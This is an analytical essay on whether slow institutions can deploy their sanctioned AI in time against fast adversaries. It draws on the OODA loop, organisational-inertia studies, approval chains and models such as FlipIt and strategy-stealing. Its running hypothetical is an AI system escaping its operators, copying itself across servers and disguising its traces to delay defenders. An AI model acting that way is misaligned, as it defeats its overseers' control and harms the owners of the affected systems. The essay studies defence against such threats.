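# Bureaucratic inertia and decision speed: can slow institutions use their AI in time against fast adversaries?

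## What decision speed means and where institutions lose time

Decision speed is how quickly an organisation can notice a threat, identify it and respond effectively. Soldiers, business writers and students of government have argued for decades about how much it matters, often over contests between a larger side and a quicker one. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence. States and large firms hold most of the money, computing power and legal authority, but they act through budgets, approvals and procedures. An opponent with its own AI may not have to wait for any of these.

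Suppose an AI system has escaped its operators' control and is copying itself from one company's servers to another's. A government agency owns a different AI system that could trace the copies and help shut them down. The agency bought this system lawfully, trained its staff on it and runs it every day on its own office network, but is not yet authorized to run it on the networks where the copies are spreading. Can the agency start using it there in time?

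The agency is the incumbent here, the established institution with more resources and more recognised authority than its challenger. It uses sanctioned AI, meaning an AI system that an institution has formally authorised for its own use. The escaped system is a rogue actor, a term that also covers a group of people who use AI without any approval process. A rogue actor need not be clever or strong. It probably has less of everything than the agency, and its only certain advantage is that it can act without waiting for approval.

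### Five steps from the first sign to an effective action

Decision latency is the time from the first detectable sign of a threat to an effective action against it. It includes any time before somebody notices the sign and any time spent on failed attempts. During this period, the agency has to detect, understand, authorise, deploy and act.

Detection is slow when the first traces are somewhere the agency is not looking, in this case in the logs of private companies. An engineer at one of them has to pick out odd traffic from thousands of harmless alerts. The company then has to decide whether to tell the government, and its lawyers may want to discuss that first.

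Understanding an incident takes even longer when the evidence fits several explanations. A criminal break-in, a faulty update and an unannounced test can look similar on the first day, and staff who have spent ten years on ransomware will tend to interpret ambiguous evidence as ransomware. The people who could tell these causes apart often work in different offices, and some of them hold information that the others are not allowed to see.

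Then somebody has to give approval, which can depend on who has legal power over a private company's servers and whether the owner consents. On government networks, an official must also formally accept the security risk of running a given system. This decision is called an authority to operate, and permission for one network does not carry over to the next. Even if each office is quick, a file that has to go through five of them in turn is slow. An institution can do some of this work before it becomes urgent by settling the conditions for approval in advance. Enow, a public-policy student at Oxford, writes in the essay *The 30-Day problem* that the European Union's AI Act does this by sorting uses into risk categories with requirements fixed beforehand, so that lower-risk uses need not wait for individual approval.

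After the tool is approved, technicians still need accounts on the other network, a connection to its logs, enough computing capacity and someone who knows how that network is set up before they can deploy it. If the agency has never rehearsed these steps, it discovers only at this point what is missing.

Carrying out a decision also takes time. Cutting off a server may take a hospital's records offline, so the operator hesitates. A rule may require a human in the loop, a person who must approve each action before the machine takes it, and that person can read only so many requests an hour. During these delays the copies move, and the agency has to detect them again.

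Because the steps run mostly one after another, a faster tool saves time only on the step it serves. If signatures take nine days, cutting detection from six hours to one minute hardly changes the total. An institution can therefore have excellent AI and still respond too late. The rogue system skips only the authorisation step; it still has to find targets, make sense of them and get its code running, and it can fail at any of these.

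### Response time and adaptation time

An institution can be slow to respond or slow to adapt. These problems need different solutions, and speed in one is weak evidence of speed in the other. Response time is how long an institution takes to act with the tools and powers it already has, usually minutes to weeks. Adaptation time is how long it takes to get new tools, rules or skills, usually months to years.

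During the career of John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot who became a theorist of war, the United States Air Force responded quickly but adapted slowly. In the introduction to Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), his biographer Grant Hammond recounts that Boyd, as an instructor, had a standing 40-dollar bet that he could let any pilot start on his tail, the better position, and out-manoeuvre them for a kill in under 40 seconds. He never lost the bet. Later, as a reformer at the Pentagon, he railed against weapons that took more than 20 years to acquire. That figure comes from a campaign against such programmes and may well describe the worst of them, but even a much lower one would be far longer than the seconds a pilot needed to respond.

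The opposite mismatch is the one in the opening case, and a recent American rule shows how it could become common. In January 2026, as Enow reports, the Pentagon issued a requirement to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. An office that complies has cut its adaptation time for that one tool to a month. The models still operate within existing legal frameworks, however, so a command could have a brand-new model on its machines and then spend days establishing who may use it against a threat on somebody else's network. (The 30 days are a target. Enow gives no figures on how often the department meets it.)

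Rehearsal and advance permission shorten response time, but adaptation time depends more on budgets, purchasing rules, hiring and structural inertia. Structural inertia is organisation researchers' term for the tendency of an organisation's core features to change more slowly than its surroundings.

### Boyd's loop

Boyd is also usually cited for the claim that the faster side wins. He wrote almost nothing for publication and lectured from slides instead. The published *Discourse* reproduces 327 of those slides.

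Boyd started from the dogfight. He wanted a fighter that could lose and regain energy more quickly than its opponent while out-turning it. When a pilot in such an aircraft turns, his pursuer begins to follow. The pilot then reverses his turn before the pursuer has come round, so the pursuer's manoeuvre is right only for the pilot's earlier position.

Boyd extended this to conflict in general. Each side goes through a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as the OODA loop. To win, he argued, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better, get inside the adversary's cycle. He gave a psychological reason, that the slower side cannot form an accurate picture of events because they change before the picture is complete. It over-reacts to some things and under-reacts to others, and eventually its whole system collapses into confusion. His examples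 included the German blitzkrieg of 1940, the American F-86 against the MiG-15 over Korea, and an Israeli raid of 1976.

Boyd advised both acting faster yourself and slowing the adversary down, but people who quote him tend to remember only the first part. A rogue AI system could do both by moving fast and by making its traces look like an ordinary fault, so that the agency would take longer to understand what it is dealing with.

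Boyd called orientation, the picture of the world that people bring to events, the most important part of the loop. Heredity, culture, past experience and unfolding circumstances shape it, and it governs what people look for, which choices they consider and how they act. If the picture is wrong, a fast cycle produces wrong actions sooner. Boyd's followers use the term "incestuous amplification" for cases where orientation distorts observation until people see only what they already believe. *Speed versus Quickness*, from Slightly East of New, a blog devoted to Boyd's ideas, treats this as harm an organisation can do to itself. On this reading, a side with better orientation can hold the initiative against an opponent whose loop is faster.

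So Boyd recommended being able to act quickly, which still leaves a commander free to wait. Slightly East of New's *Practitioner's notebook, May 2018* (2018), whose writer used to get phone calls from Boyd about the wording of his slides, points out that Boyd wrote of "the ability to operate" at a faster tempo. Boyd also warned that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative end in chaos, while harmony and initiative without variety and rapidity end in rigidity. The usual danger for a bureaucracy is rigidity, but one that suddenly hurries risks chaos.

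His remedy is relevant to institutions that buy AI to be faster. He complained that after a run of failed American command exercises and operations, the institutions responded with more sensors, computers and communications, as if hardware were the solution. He preferred to have leaders and subordinates share enough experience that they read a situation alike. The leader can then state the aim and let the subordinates choose the means without asking. Of the five steps, this shortens authorisation, while more sensors mainly shorten detection.

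Boyd's OODA loop may not apply well beyond air combat. In the Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman defend Boyd because he stressed relative tempo, and they reject the harshest attacks on him, but they report that some scholars found the idea hard to scale up to the operational and strategic levels of war. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, makes a related objection to using the loop in discussions of military AI, which is that Boyd developed it for pilots in direct air-to-air encounters under symmetrical circumstances. A contest between an agency and an escaped AI system is far from symmetrical. A pilot also controls his weapon directly and can turn without anyone's approval, so he barely faces authorisation and deployment, the two steps at which an agency is likely to lose much of its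 time.

The claim is also hard to test. A researcher would have to time both sides through observation, orientation, decision and action without looking at who won, then check whether the faster side won more often than its numbers and equipment would predict. Boyd instead inferred the pattern from campaigns he had gathered, and presented it in briefings that he kept revising (Hammond has seen 19 versions). F-86 pilots may have won because their aircraft changed manoeuvre faster or because they were better trained, and we cannot tell which from kill counts. A defender of the theory can always say that a fast loser was badly oriented. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, that a late decision may respond to a situation that has already changed, but no estimate of how often this decides a contest.

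### Two expectations

On one view, the incumbent's resources and authority outweigh its slowness. An institution with deep reserves can absorb early losses and keep going. It can order a hosting company to switch off machines, freeze payments and call on allies, whereas a rogue actor depends on servers and electricity that mostly belong to others. The fast side's early victories may also create new opponents. *The Weakness of OODA* (From the Green Notebook, 2021) gives the example of Napoleon, whose successes provoked the alliance that ended his empire. It also cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition forces defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour campaign, yet few people would call the next three decades of Western policy in Iraq a success. The Gulf War is a weaker example here because the fast side was also the rich one, but it does show that speed in battle need not settle the larger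 contest.

Slow procedure may also prevent mistakes. *Gotta Go Fast* (2019) observes that the start-up motto "move fast and break things" assumes that one can repair what one breaks. Sometimes going faster only means reaching disaster sooner. Enow writes that false positives from China's COVID-tracking apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns, with no effective mechanism for challenge or review. If an agency responding to a rogue system wrongly disconnects a hospital, it causes some of the harm it was trying to prevent.

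The contrary view is that resources matter only once they can be used against the adversary. The agency's budget has no effect on the copies on day one, and by day nine there may be too many copies to find, or the damage may be beyond repair. Boyd's slides quote Napoleon: "Space we can recover, time never." The argument from reversibility also counts against delay when the harm is permanent. Waiting is then as irrevocable as a rash act, so an institution cannot treat it as the safe choice. Legal authority loses value with delay too, since a lawful order to switch off a server achieves little after the system has left it.

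Much of the disagreement is about how long the contest lasts and whether the incumbent can recover from its early losses. An incumbent that can recover has time, in a contest lasting months, to use its greater resources and even to buy new tools. If the damage is done in hours, response time is nearly all that matters. The weaker side does not always rely on speed. In 1938, for example, Mao Zedong argued that China should beat a militarily superior Japan by prolonging the war.

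No war or crisis of exactly this kind has happened, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of theories of organisation and of conflict, statistics on past wars and markets, audits of government purchasing and approval, measurements of how fast attackers exploit software flaws and defenders repair them, inquiries into past crises, experiments on human approval, the record of standing rules that delegate authority, and the AI incidents of 2026. Each kind covers only part of the problem. For example, approval records can measure the wait for a signature, but they do not show whether an enemy would have exploited it. War statistics record who won, but seldom how long anyone took to decide.

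## Theories of why large organisations change slowly

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman published a theory of why institutions can be slow to change even if everyone inside is competent. Their theory of structural inertia comes from organisational ecology, which studies how populations of organisations change as new ones start and old ones fail.

### Slowness as a product of selection

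Hannan and Freeman began from the premise that outsiders, such as customers and investors, want organisations to be reliable and accountable. A reliable organisation delivers what it promised, on time and at the promised quality. An accountable one can document how it used its resources and which rules led to a given result. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) illustrates the value of reliability with Eastern Airlines, which kept spare aircraft ready so that it could guarantee every passenger a seat on its shuttle service. In June 1961 it provided an aircraft for a single passenger, and the publicity more than made up for the money the flight lost.

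An organisation can keep such promises only if it does much the same thing next year as this year, even after many of its staff have left. It does this by formalising its goals and standardising its work, which makes change harder because staff acquire an interest in the existing arrangements and defend them. Over time the organisations that outsiders trust survive and the erratic ones fail, so the survivors tend to be those that resist change. This can happen even when the staff are competent. In the case of the escaped AI system, the records and sign-offs that delay the agency are part of the reason a private company might let the agency onto its servers at all.

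Hannan and Freeman's theory is about an organisation's core features: its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and the kinds of client it serves. They expected other features to change more easily. Buying an AI tool to summarise documents probably doesn't change an agency's core features. Letting the tool decide which servers to disconnect changes who holds authority, so the theory predicts much more resistance.

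Hannan and Freeman defined an organisation's inertia relative to the speed of change outside it. An agency that needs 18 months to reorganise has little inertia if the threats it faces change once a decade, but a great deal if they change every three months. Faster AI development could therefore increase an institution's inertia even if the institution works as fast as before.

The theory also predicts that older and larger organisations change their core features less often, and that changing them is dangerous because a reorganisation makes an organisation less reliable, at least for a while. *Cascading Organizational Change* (Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, 2003) offers a model of why this disruption can last so long. A change in one unit puts other units in breach of the new rules, so they have to change too. The time spent reorganising then depends on how tightly the units are connected and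 how long each takes to adjust. If one office's new procedure forces changes in twelve others, and each needs two weeks, the organisation spends 24 office-weeks on adjustment and is more likely to miss opportunities while it adjusts.

The same three authors connected this to selection in *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004). They proved that, under their assumptions, the median level of inertia in a closed population rises over time. Selection favours inertia more strongly where organisations are intricate and their internal structure is opaque. Managers in such organisations have limited foresight and underestimate how long a reorganisation will take and what it will cost. They therefore start changes that turn out badly, and organisations that don't reorganise do better.

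Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, summarise the field's classical position as the view that populations of organisations change mainly through births and deaths. This assumption fits governments poorly, because a defence ministry, unlike an airline, almost never goes bankrupt. If selection makes public agencies inert, it probably works through budgets, elections and public inquiries, which may reward different things from a market. Staff defending familiar arrangements would slow an agency whatever the role of selection.

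### Testing the theory on airlines and biotech firms

Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on American airlines. A federal board controlled which airlines could enter the industry and what they charged until 24 October 1978, when deregulation removed those controls. This was the sudden change in environment that the test needed. Kelly and Amburgey followed 136 airlines from 1962 to 1985 and recorded four kinds of strategic change: going from one product, such as passengers, to several; going from several to one; diversifying by acquiring other businesses; and selling such businesses off.

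None of the four kinds of change became more likely after deregulation. Once Kelly and Amburgey allowed for age, size and earlier changes, the two that involved buying or selling businesses were significantly less likely. Older airlines made two of the four changes less often, as the theory predicts, but larger airlines made only one less often. None of the changes significantly affected an airline's chance of failing, although the theory predicts that they raise it. The clearest pattern was that an airline that had made one kind of change was more likely to make the same kind again, which Kelly and Amburgey call momentum.

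They had expected deregulation to prompt more change, and when it didn't, they counted that as evidence against inertia theory. But the result could equally support the theory, since firms that stay the same while their industry is transformed are inert by Hannan and Freeman's definition. The survival result is harder to reconcile with the theory. Still, the study covers only 89 strategic changes, ten of them in the rarest category. It also leaves out several of the main ways airlines adapted, such as hub-and-spoke routes, frequent-flyer programmes and new fare structures, so an airline that rebuilt its entire route network could count as unchanged.

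Other early tests had conflicting results. Kelly and Amburgey cite studies of voluntary organisations and day-care centres in Toronto in which older organisations changed more often, and a study of Californian savings and loan associations in which three kinds of core change raised the risk of failure and five did not. They concluded that the theory needs substantial modification. In 2003 Hannan, who helped invent the theory, and his colleagues reviewed a larger body of research on change and failure and judged that it generally supported the theory's basic insights.

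He also took part in a later test that measured speed itself. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2014), in *Age-Related Structural Inertia*, define inertia as a decline in the maximum speed at which an organisation can change its structure as it ages. Nobody can observe that maximum, so they used patents as a stand-in. They described each patent by which of 2,458 technical subclasses its citations fall into, and measured how much the mix of subclasses across all of a firm's patents changed from one year to the next. If a firm's new patents draw on the same subclasses as its old ones, the mix hardly changes.

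The data cover 61 biotechnology firms and 440 yearly observations from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Estimates that compare each firm with its younger self imply that speed starts at roughly 8.5 units, where one unit is a difference of one subclass, and falls by about 4.7 in the first five years of a firm's life and 3.3 in the next five. A second comparison, which allows for differences between calendar years but not for lasting differences between firms, gives an initial decline about a third as steep.

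The exact size of this effect is uncertain. The first comparison cannot separate ageing from anything else that slowed the whole industry in those years. The measure also averages over all of a firm's patents, so one novel patent moves the average less in older firms, which usually hold more patents. Le Mens and colleagues control for the number of patents and report that speed still declines when computed in other ways. More fundamentally, they assume that these firms always change at a constant share of their maximum speed, and that distance between patents reflects distance between organisational structures. They consider both assumptions plausible in biotechnology but did not test them.

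They attribute the decline to people resisting changes to arrangements they have lived with for a long time. As an organisation ages, its members' average tenure rises, even with steady turnover, and its rules get older too. Resistance slows change, which lets the rules grow older still. In this model, an organisation that puts off change for a while is slower to change afterwards than it would have been. Regular reorganisation might keep an agency in practice, but mostly for similar changes, since the airlines' momentum mostly carried over to changes of the same kind. Yearly software upgrades may do little to prepare an agency for handing decisions to a machine.

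### Routines prepared in advance

Explanations of why newcomers overtake established firms usually start with structural inertia. But an institution that never changes could still respond quickly if it already had the right routine. Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made such routines central to his account of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, first in a 1969 article and then in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

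Allison proposed an organisational process model alongside the usual explanation of a government's action, which treated it as if one person had chosen it to serve a purpose. His model describes a government as a loose collection of large organisations, each responsible for part of a problem. Each organisation follows standard operating procedures, which are fixed routines that it carries out when it recognises a type of situation. Leaders can choose which routine to start and can sometimes adjust it, but they can seldom get one that nobody has prepared. An organisation's current behaviour is therefore the best guide to what it will do next.

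Allison used the model to explain why the Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba in great secrecy but then built the launch sites without camouflage and in much the same layout as at home, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. This makes little sense if a single mind planned the whole operation, but more sense if one organisation handled the shipping while another built the sites as it always had in the Soviet Union, where it had not needed to hide them.

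On the American side, a committee decided on 4 October to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles did not take place until 14 October. Bad weather caused some of the delay, but Allison stressed a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over which of them should fly the mission. In terms of the five steps, the government already had its suspicions and the aircraft to check them, but lost days on authorisation.

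Routines then shaped President Kennedy's choices. Some of his advisers wanted a small air strike on the missiles alone. The Air Force offered a far larger attack, based on plans it had drawn up for other contingencies, and would not promise to destroy every missile, partly because it classed them as mobile. Civilian experts re-examined the question in the second week and decided that the missiles were less mobile than the Air Force had classed them, but Kennedy had already chosen a naval blockade, for which the Navy had the ships and procedures. He announced it on the evening of 22 October, and it was in force on the morning of 24 October. A large institution can evidently act within two days when it is ordered to do something it has prepared for.

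Allison had no access to Soviet archives, so he inferred Soviet routines from their apparent results. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond raised a deeper objection in "Rethinking Allison's Models" (1992). They argued that simple rules can interact to produce complicated behaviour, so Allison could not conclude that organisations behave simply and predictably just because they follow simple routines. A procedure with ten yes-or-no conditions, for example, distinguishes 1,024 situations, and several offices following such procedures at once can surprise even the people who wrote the procedures. Bendor and Hammond also argued that Allison treated routines too much as a constraint, because an organisation can handle more than any individual could by dividing a problem among specialists who work at the same time.

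If they are right, an institution can be both fast and flexible, provided somebody has written and rehearsed enough branches beforehand. It still has to recognise which branch applies. Official inquiries into several disasters describe what happens when an event does not fit an organisation's routine.

### Approval chains

Some routines exist to give other people a say. Political scientists call an office a veto point if an action cannot go ahead without its consent.

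Suppose ten offices must sign a file in turn, and each has a 90% chance of signing on time, whatever the others do. The chance that all ten sign on time is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so about two files in three are delayed somewhere. If only three offices must sign, the chance that all of them are on time rises to 73%. For all ten to sign on time in 90% of cases, each office would have to be on time about 99% of the time.

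The 35% figure assumes that the ten offices' delays are independent. If they share a single cause, such as a public holiday, the whole chain could be on time as much as 90% of the time. The calculation also treats an hour's delay the same as a month's. Letting the offices work in parallel would shorten the total wait, but the chance that nobody is late would still be 35%. If 90% is instead the chance that each office consents, the action has a 35% chance of going ahead on the first attempt. Whether that is bad depends on the action, since an office may have good reason to refuse, such as noticing that the server involved belongs to a hospital.

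Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, applies a similar worry to AI oversight. He separates the visible apparatus of governance (committees, ethics policies, reporting systems) from an organisation's actual ability to change or stop an AI system, and suggests that growing regulatory pressure can expand the apparatus while weakening the ability. Authority spreads across legal, compliance, security and audit departments, and some of the new bodies only advise. Vendors and cloud providers control the systems for which the organisation remains accountable. Layers of approval and fear of liability slow any intervention, "precisely when quick coordination is needed".

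Frimpong expects the effect to be strongest where AI systems are complex, outside suppliers are very important and internal authority is weak. He does not argue against regulation. One of his remedies is a concentrated veto, held by people who can pause a deployment without asking anyone else. This differs from the ten-signature problem, in which many offices can each block an action. A single office with this veto speeds up authorisation when the danger comes from the institution's own AI, but it does not help against a rogue system on someone else's servers.

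The hypothesis has not yet been tested. Frimpong presents six propositions as a basis for research, lists signs to look for, such as slow escalation and delayed decisions to intervene, and proposes an index of the gap between formal governance and real control. He has not measured whether heavily regulated organisations take longer to stop a faulty AI system. Even if they do, regulation might not be the cause. Banks and hospitals attract more rules partly because their systems are complicated and their mistakes can be serious, and either factor could slow an intervention under any rules. A fair test would time interventions in similar organisations before and after a new requirement, and count the harmful interventions that the added approvals prevented.

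## Mathematical models of a fast side against a slow side

The harm from a late approval depends on what the opponent does in the meantime. Mathematical models cannot predict what a real opponent will do, but building one requires stating assumptions, which helps show when a slow side could still win.

### The cost of delay under exponential growth

Suppose the copies of the escaped AI system double in number every d days, and the agency needs T days before it can act. During the delay their number grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). With d = 2 and T = 14 there is time for seven doublings, so the agency faces 128 times as many copies as on the first day. (These numbers, like all the others in this example, are illustrative.)

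How much the delay matters depends on the doubling time. The copies would quadruple in the same 14 days if they doubled every week, but would multiply more than 16,000-fold if they doubled every day. With a two-day doubling time, the agency halves the number of copies it faces for every two days it saves, whether in detection or in signatures.

The same assumptions give a rough estimate of how much extra capacity would make up for a slow start. Suppose the escape begins with ten copies, and the agency can remove 100 a day once it starts. A population that doubles every two days grows at a continuous rate of about 35% a day, so the agency can shrink it only while there are fewer than about 290 copies. Ten copies become 290 between day nine and day ten. An agency that starts on day eight can therefore remove them all, but one that starts on day 14 faces 1,280 copies, which multiply faster than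 it can remove them. Doubling the agency's capacity would postpone the deadline by only two days. A tenfold increase would postpone it by six or seven, which is enough for the agency that starts on day 14.

Growth at this pace cannot last, because the copies need servers to run on. The simplest way to include a ceiling is to let each copy's growth rate fall in proportion to the share of servers they already occupy. This gives the logistic curve, N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × 2^(−t/d)), where N₀ is the starting number and K the ceiling. If only 1,000 servers are within reach, ten copies become 564 after a 14-day delay, a 56-fold increase. Another 14 days of delay less than doubles that number, to 994.

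The ceiling on the number of copies can also change who wins. With 1,000 servers, the copies never increase by more than about 87 a day, so an agency that removes 100 a day will clear them all however late it starts, and will need about five weeks if it waits until they occupy every server. With 10,000 servers, the copies can increase by up to 870 a day, so the agency will again fail if it starts too late. An institution that expects to be slow can therefore help itself by lowering the ceiling in advance, for example by controlling who can rent the machines that such a system needs.

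All this assumes that damage is proportional to the number of copies. If one copy steals its target within the first hour, the doubling time doesn't matter. The example also assumes that a server stays clean once the agency has cleaned it, but intruders often come back.

### FlipIt, a game of repeated takeover

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker and a defender who keep retaking the same resource, such as a server, a password or a whole network. Either player can take control at any time by pressing a button, but each press lowers that player's score. Neither sees the other's presses, so a player discovers who was in control only by pressing. The attacker's press represents a successful break-in, and the defender's represents a clean-up, such as reinstalling software or resetting every password.

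In the simplest version, both sides move at fixed intervals, but each starts at a random time, so neither knows the other's schedule. Suppose the agency cleans its network every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 7. The chance that a clean-up falls between one break-in and the next is 7/30. When it does, the agency has control until the next break-in, which is on average half of the 7 days. Its share of the time is therefore 7/30 × 1/2, or about 12%. In general, the slower side's share is its move rate divided by twice the faster side's rate.

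An agency that cleaned up every 14 days would control the network a quarter of the time, and one that matched the attacker's speed would control it half the time. To control it 90% of the time, the agency would have to clean up every 1.4 days, five times as fast as the attacker. These intervals are again illustrative, and only measurement can show how quickly organisations patch their machines.

Each side's score is its share of the time in control minus the cost of its moves, measured in the same units. Suppose a break-in costs the attacker the equivalent of one day in control, while a clean-up costs the agency ten, because it has to take services offline and pay for the labour. Van Dijk and colleagues worked out the rates of moving at which neither side could raise its score by changing its own rate. With these costs, the attacker moves every 20 days and the agency every 200. The agency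 holds the network 5% of the time, but its clean-ups cost the equivalent of the same 5%, so its score is zero. The agency moves slowly because of the cost of clean-ups, not because its staff are slow. Moving more often would not raise its score, since each extra clean-up would win back ten days of control on average and cost the equivalent of ten.

The result reverses if the defender's moves take fewer resources than the attacker's, and the defender may even be able to make attacks pointless. Suppose a break-in takes resources worth ten days of control to the attacker. If the agency cleans up more often than every 20 days, the attacker gets less than ten days of control per break-in on average and is better off giving up. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the resources each clean-up takes. They see promise in virtual machines, which technicians can rebuild from a clean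 copy much more easily than a physical computer. Requiring separate approval for every clean-up lengthens the interval between clean-ups and increases the resources each one takes.

Besides being faster, an attacker can gain an advantage by predicting the defender's clean-ups. If they follow a fixed schedule, an attacker who learns when the last one took place can work out the schedule and break in just after each one. Against an agency that cleans up every 30 days, this attacker needs only one break-in a month to hold the network almost all the time. The uninformed attacker held it 88% of the time with more than four break-ins a month. The defender can prevent this by making the intervals between clean-ups unpredictable. With random gaps that average 30 days, the agency would still hold the network about 11% of the time against an attacker who breaks in every 7 days. Large institutions tend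 to work to fixed schedules, so varying the intervals may be an easier improvement for them than acting faster.

In FlipIt, every move succeeds immediately, and control is worth the same every day. Van Dijk and colleagues intend it for attackers who want lasting control, so it is of little use for studying an intruder who needs only an hour. It also covers only one resource. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several, since real systems usually have more than one.

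### The Red Queen model of insurgency

The players in FlipIt pay as much for their hundredth move as for their first, whereas real opponents learn. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked for the effects of learning in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier, and measured the intervals between those days. They then fitted a formula that researchers had long used for learning in factories and operating theatres:

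τ_n = τ_1 n^(−b)

Here τ_1 is the first interval, τ_n is the nth, and b describes how quickly the intervals shrink. If the first interval is 100 days, b has the following effect.

| b | 4th interval | 25th interval | What it means in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 200 days | 500 days | The military is making advances of its own |
| 0 | 100 days | 100 days | The military matches each insurgent advance |
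| 0.5 | 50 days | 20 days | The lead changes as if by coin tosses |
| 1 | 25 days | 4 days | The military adapts too little or not at all |

The name comes from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. She represents the insurgents in the model, and a "Blue King" represents the military. Johnson and colleagues assume that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to the Red Queen's lead, an abstract measure of advantage that changes with each fatal day. If the military never counters an advance, her lead grows in proportion to n, which gives b = 1. If the military counters every advance promptly, her lead and b both stay near zero. If her lead is equally likely to go up or down by one at each step, its typical size after n steps is the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5.

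So b can be positive even if insurgents are no better at adapting. With fair coins, about half the provinces would drift in the insurgents' favour and turn violent, and the rest would stay fairly quiet. Johnson and colleagues point out that about half the provinces had too few fatal days to analyse, including nine of Iraq's 18. They also note that luck and clever tactics produce the same mathematics. Even if their model is right, a province with b = 0.5 is weak evidence that small groups out-adapt large armies.

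In Afghanistan, between 2001 and the summer of 2010, the provincial values of b were scattered around 0.5, with a few above 1. Provinces with a longer first interval escalated faster. The line b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ_1 − 1.25 accounts for about 90% of the variation in b (R² = 0.9). For a first interval of 100 days, the line gives b = 0.57, so the next two intervals should be about 67 and 53 days. A worked example from the University of Vermont gives about two months and seven weeks. Some of this regularity may come from the fitting itself, because each province's b and τ_1 are the slope and starting point of the same fitted curve, and a curve that starts too high also has to fall too steeply.

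Roadside bombings in Iraqi provinces followed a similar pattern, with more scatter, but only until around the time of the American troop surge. After that the intervals generally lengthened and b turned negative. The larger and supposedly slower side had got ahead, though we can't tell from the fit whether the extra troops were the reason.

*The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a response to the *Science* version on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, makes the same complaint about the whole model, that fitting a curve does not identify a cause. The study dismissed rival explanations largely by comparing trend charts, and it left civilians out of the model, although much of a counterinsurgency war is about their support. More patrols, a better supply of explosives or a change in local sympathies could produce a similar curve. The response adds that the 440 fatal bomb attacks in the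 Afghan data are about 2% of the at least 21,000 bombs that exploded or that troops found. Brian Tivnan, one of the model's creators, told Live Science in *Deadly Dance Between Taliban and U.S. Forces Mirrors Predator and Prey Evolution*, "We stop short of identifying what the causes and effects are."

Another critique, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, objects that the published article offers predictions without properly testing them on data not used in the fit. *Dynamic Red Queen* partly meets this objection, since it predicts a province's later fatal days from its first interval and a line fitted to the other provinces. It reports that even the worst prediction had the right order of magnitude, which still allows large errors. Johnson later maintained in *Escalation, timing and severity of insurgent and terrorist events* (2011) that the recent critiques had fundamental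 flaws of their own.

Johnson and colleagues' work is also limited as evidence about decision speed, because they counted the days between deaths and did not time anyone's decisions. Many things besides slow approvals can change the number of days between deaths.

Garcia-Bernardo, Dodds and Johnson (2018) later applied the formula to a case closer to bureaucratic delay. *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* fits it to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, where the strong side was the attacker. The strikes first became much more frequent (a large positive b) and then much rarer (a large negative b). Because the people under attack had no air defences, Garcia-Bernardo and colleagues infer that the slowdown came from constraints inside the strong side, such as political opposition. This is plausible, but they reached it by elimination, and a shortage of known targets could also have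 slowed the strikes. Their simulation reproduces the slowdown, but they had set b to 0.5 for the first 50 simulated attacks and to −0.5 for the last 50.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

A slow institution with far more resources than a fast rival might not need to find a good strategy first if it can copy the rival's afterwards. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano stated a precise version of this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with ours) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain it a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence that its holders can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

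The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some symmetric games, an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy in such a game, the first player could make any move and then follow that same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

To apply the assumption to an incumbent, suppose it holds 99% of all resources and a rogue AI holds 1%. Divide the incumbent's holdings into 99 parts, each as large as the rogue's. If every part can do as well as the rogue, the incumbent keeps its 99%. This requires several things to be true:

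- The incumbent can observe the rogue's strategy or work it out.
- It has the right kind of resources to carry out the strategy, and its own rules allow it to.
- The strategy works as well for a latecomer as for the first to use it.
- The rogue gains little ground before the incumbent has finished copying.

Slowness affects the last of these most directly, and the delay formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rogue's strategy doubles its resources every two days, while the incumbent's stay constant until it has copied the strategy. After 14 days the rogue has grown from 1 unit to 128, and the incumbent still has 99. If both then grow at the same rate, the incumbent's share stays at 44%. If the strategy instead takes a year to double the rogue's resources, a 14-day delay barely reduces the incumbent's share, and the incumbent would lose its majority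 only after a delay of more than six and a half years. The assumption can therefore be reasonable for slow competition over investment or territory but badly wrong for an attack that spreads over days.

Some strategies also lose their value once somebody has used them. If the rogue has taken over the only servers of a certain kind, the incumbent cannot copy that move. And if the rogue changes its strategy every week while the incumbent needs a month to understand each one and approve copying it, the incumbent is always carrying out an old strategy, like the pursuer in Boyd's dogfight. Other failures have little to do with time. For example, an agency may understand how a rogue system breaks into hospital servers and still have no right to do the same.

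In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to steal it. He also doubted that even successful copying would get people most of what they really want, and cited situations where speed matters. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. He also suggested another way it could fail, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

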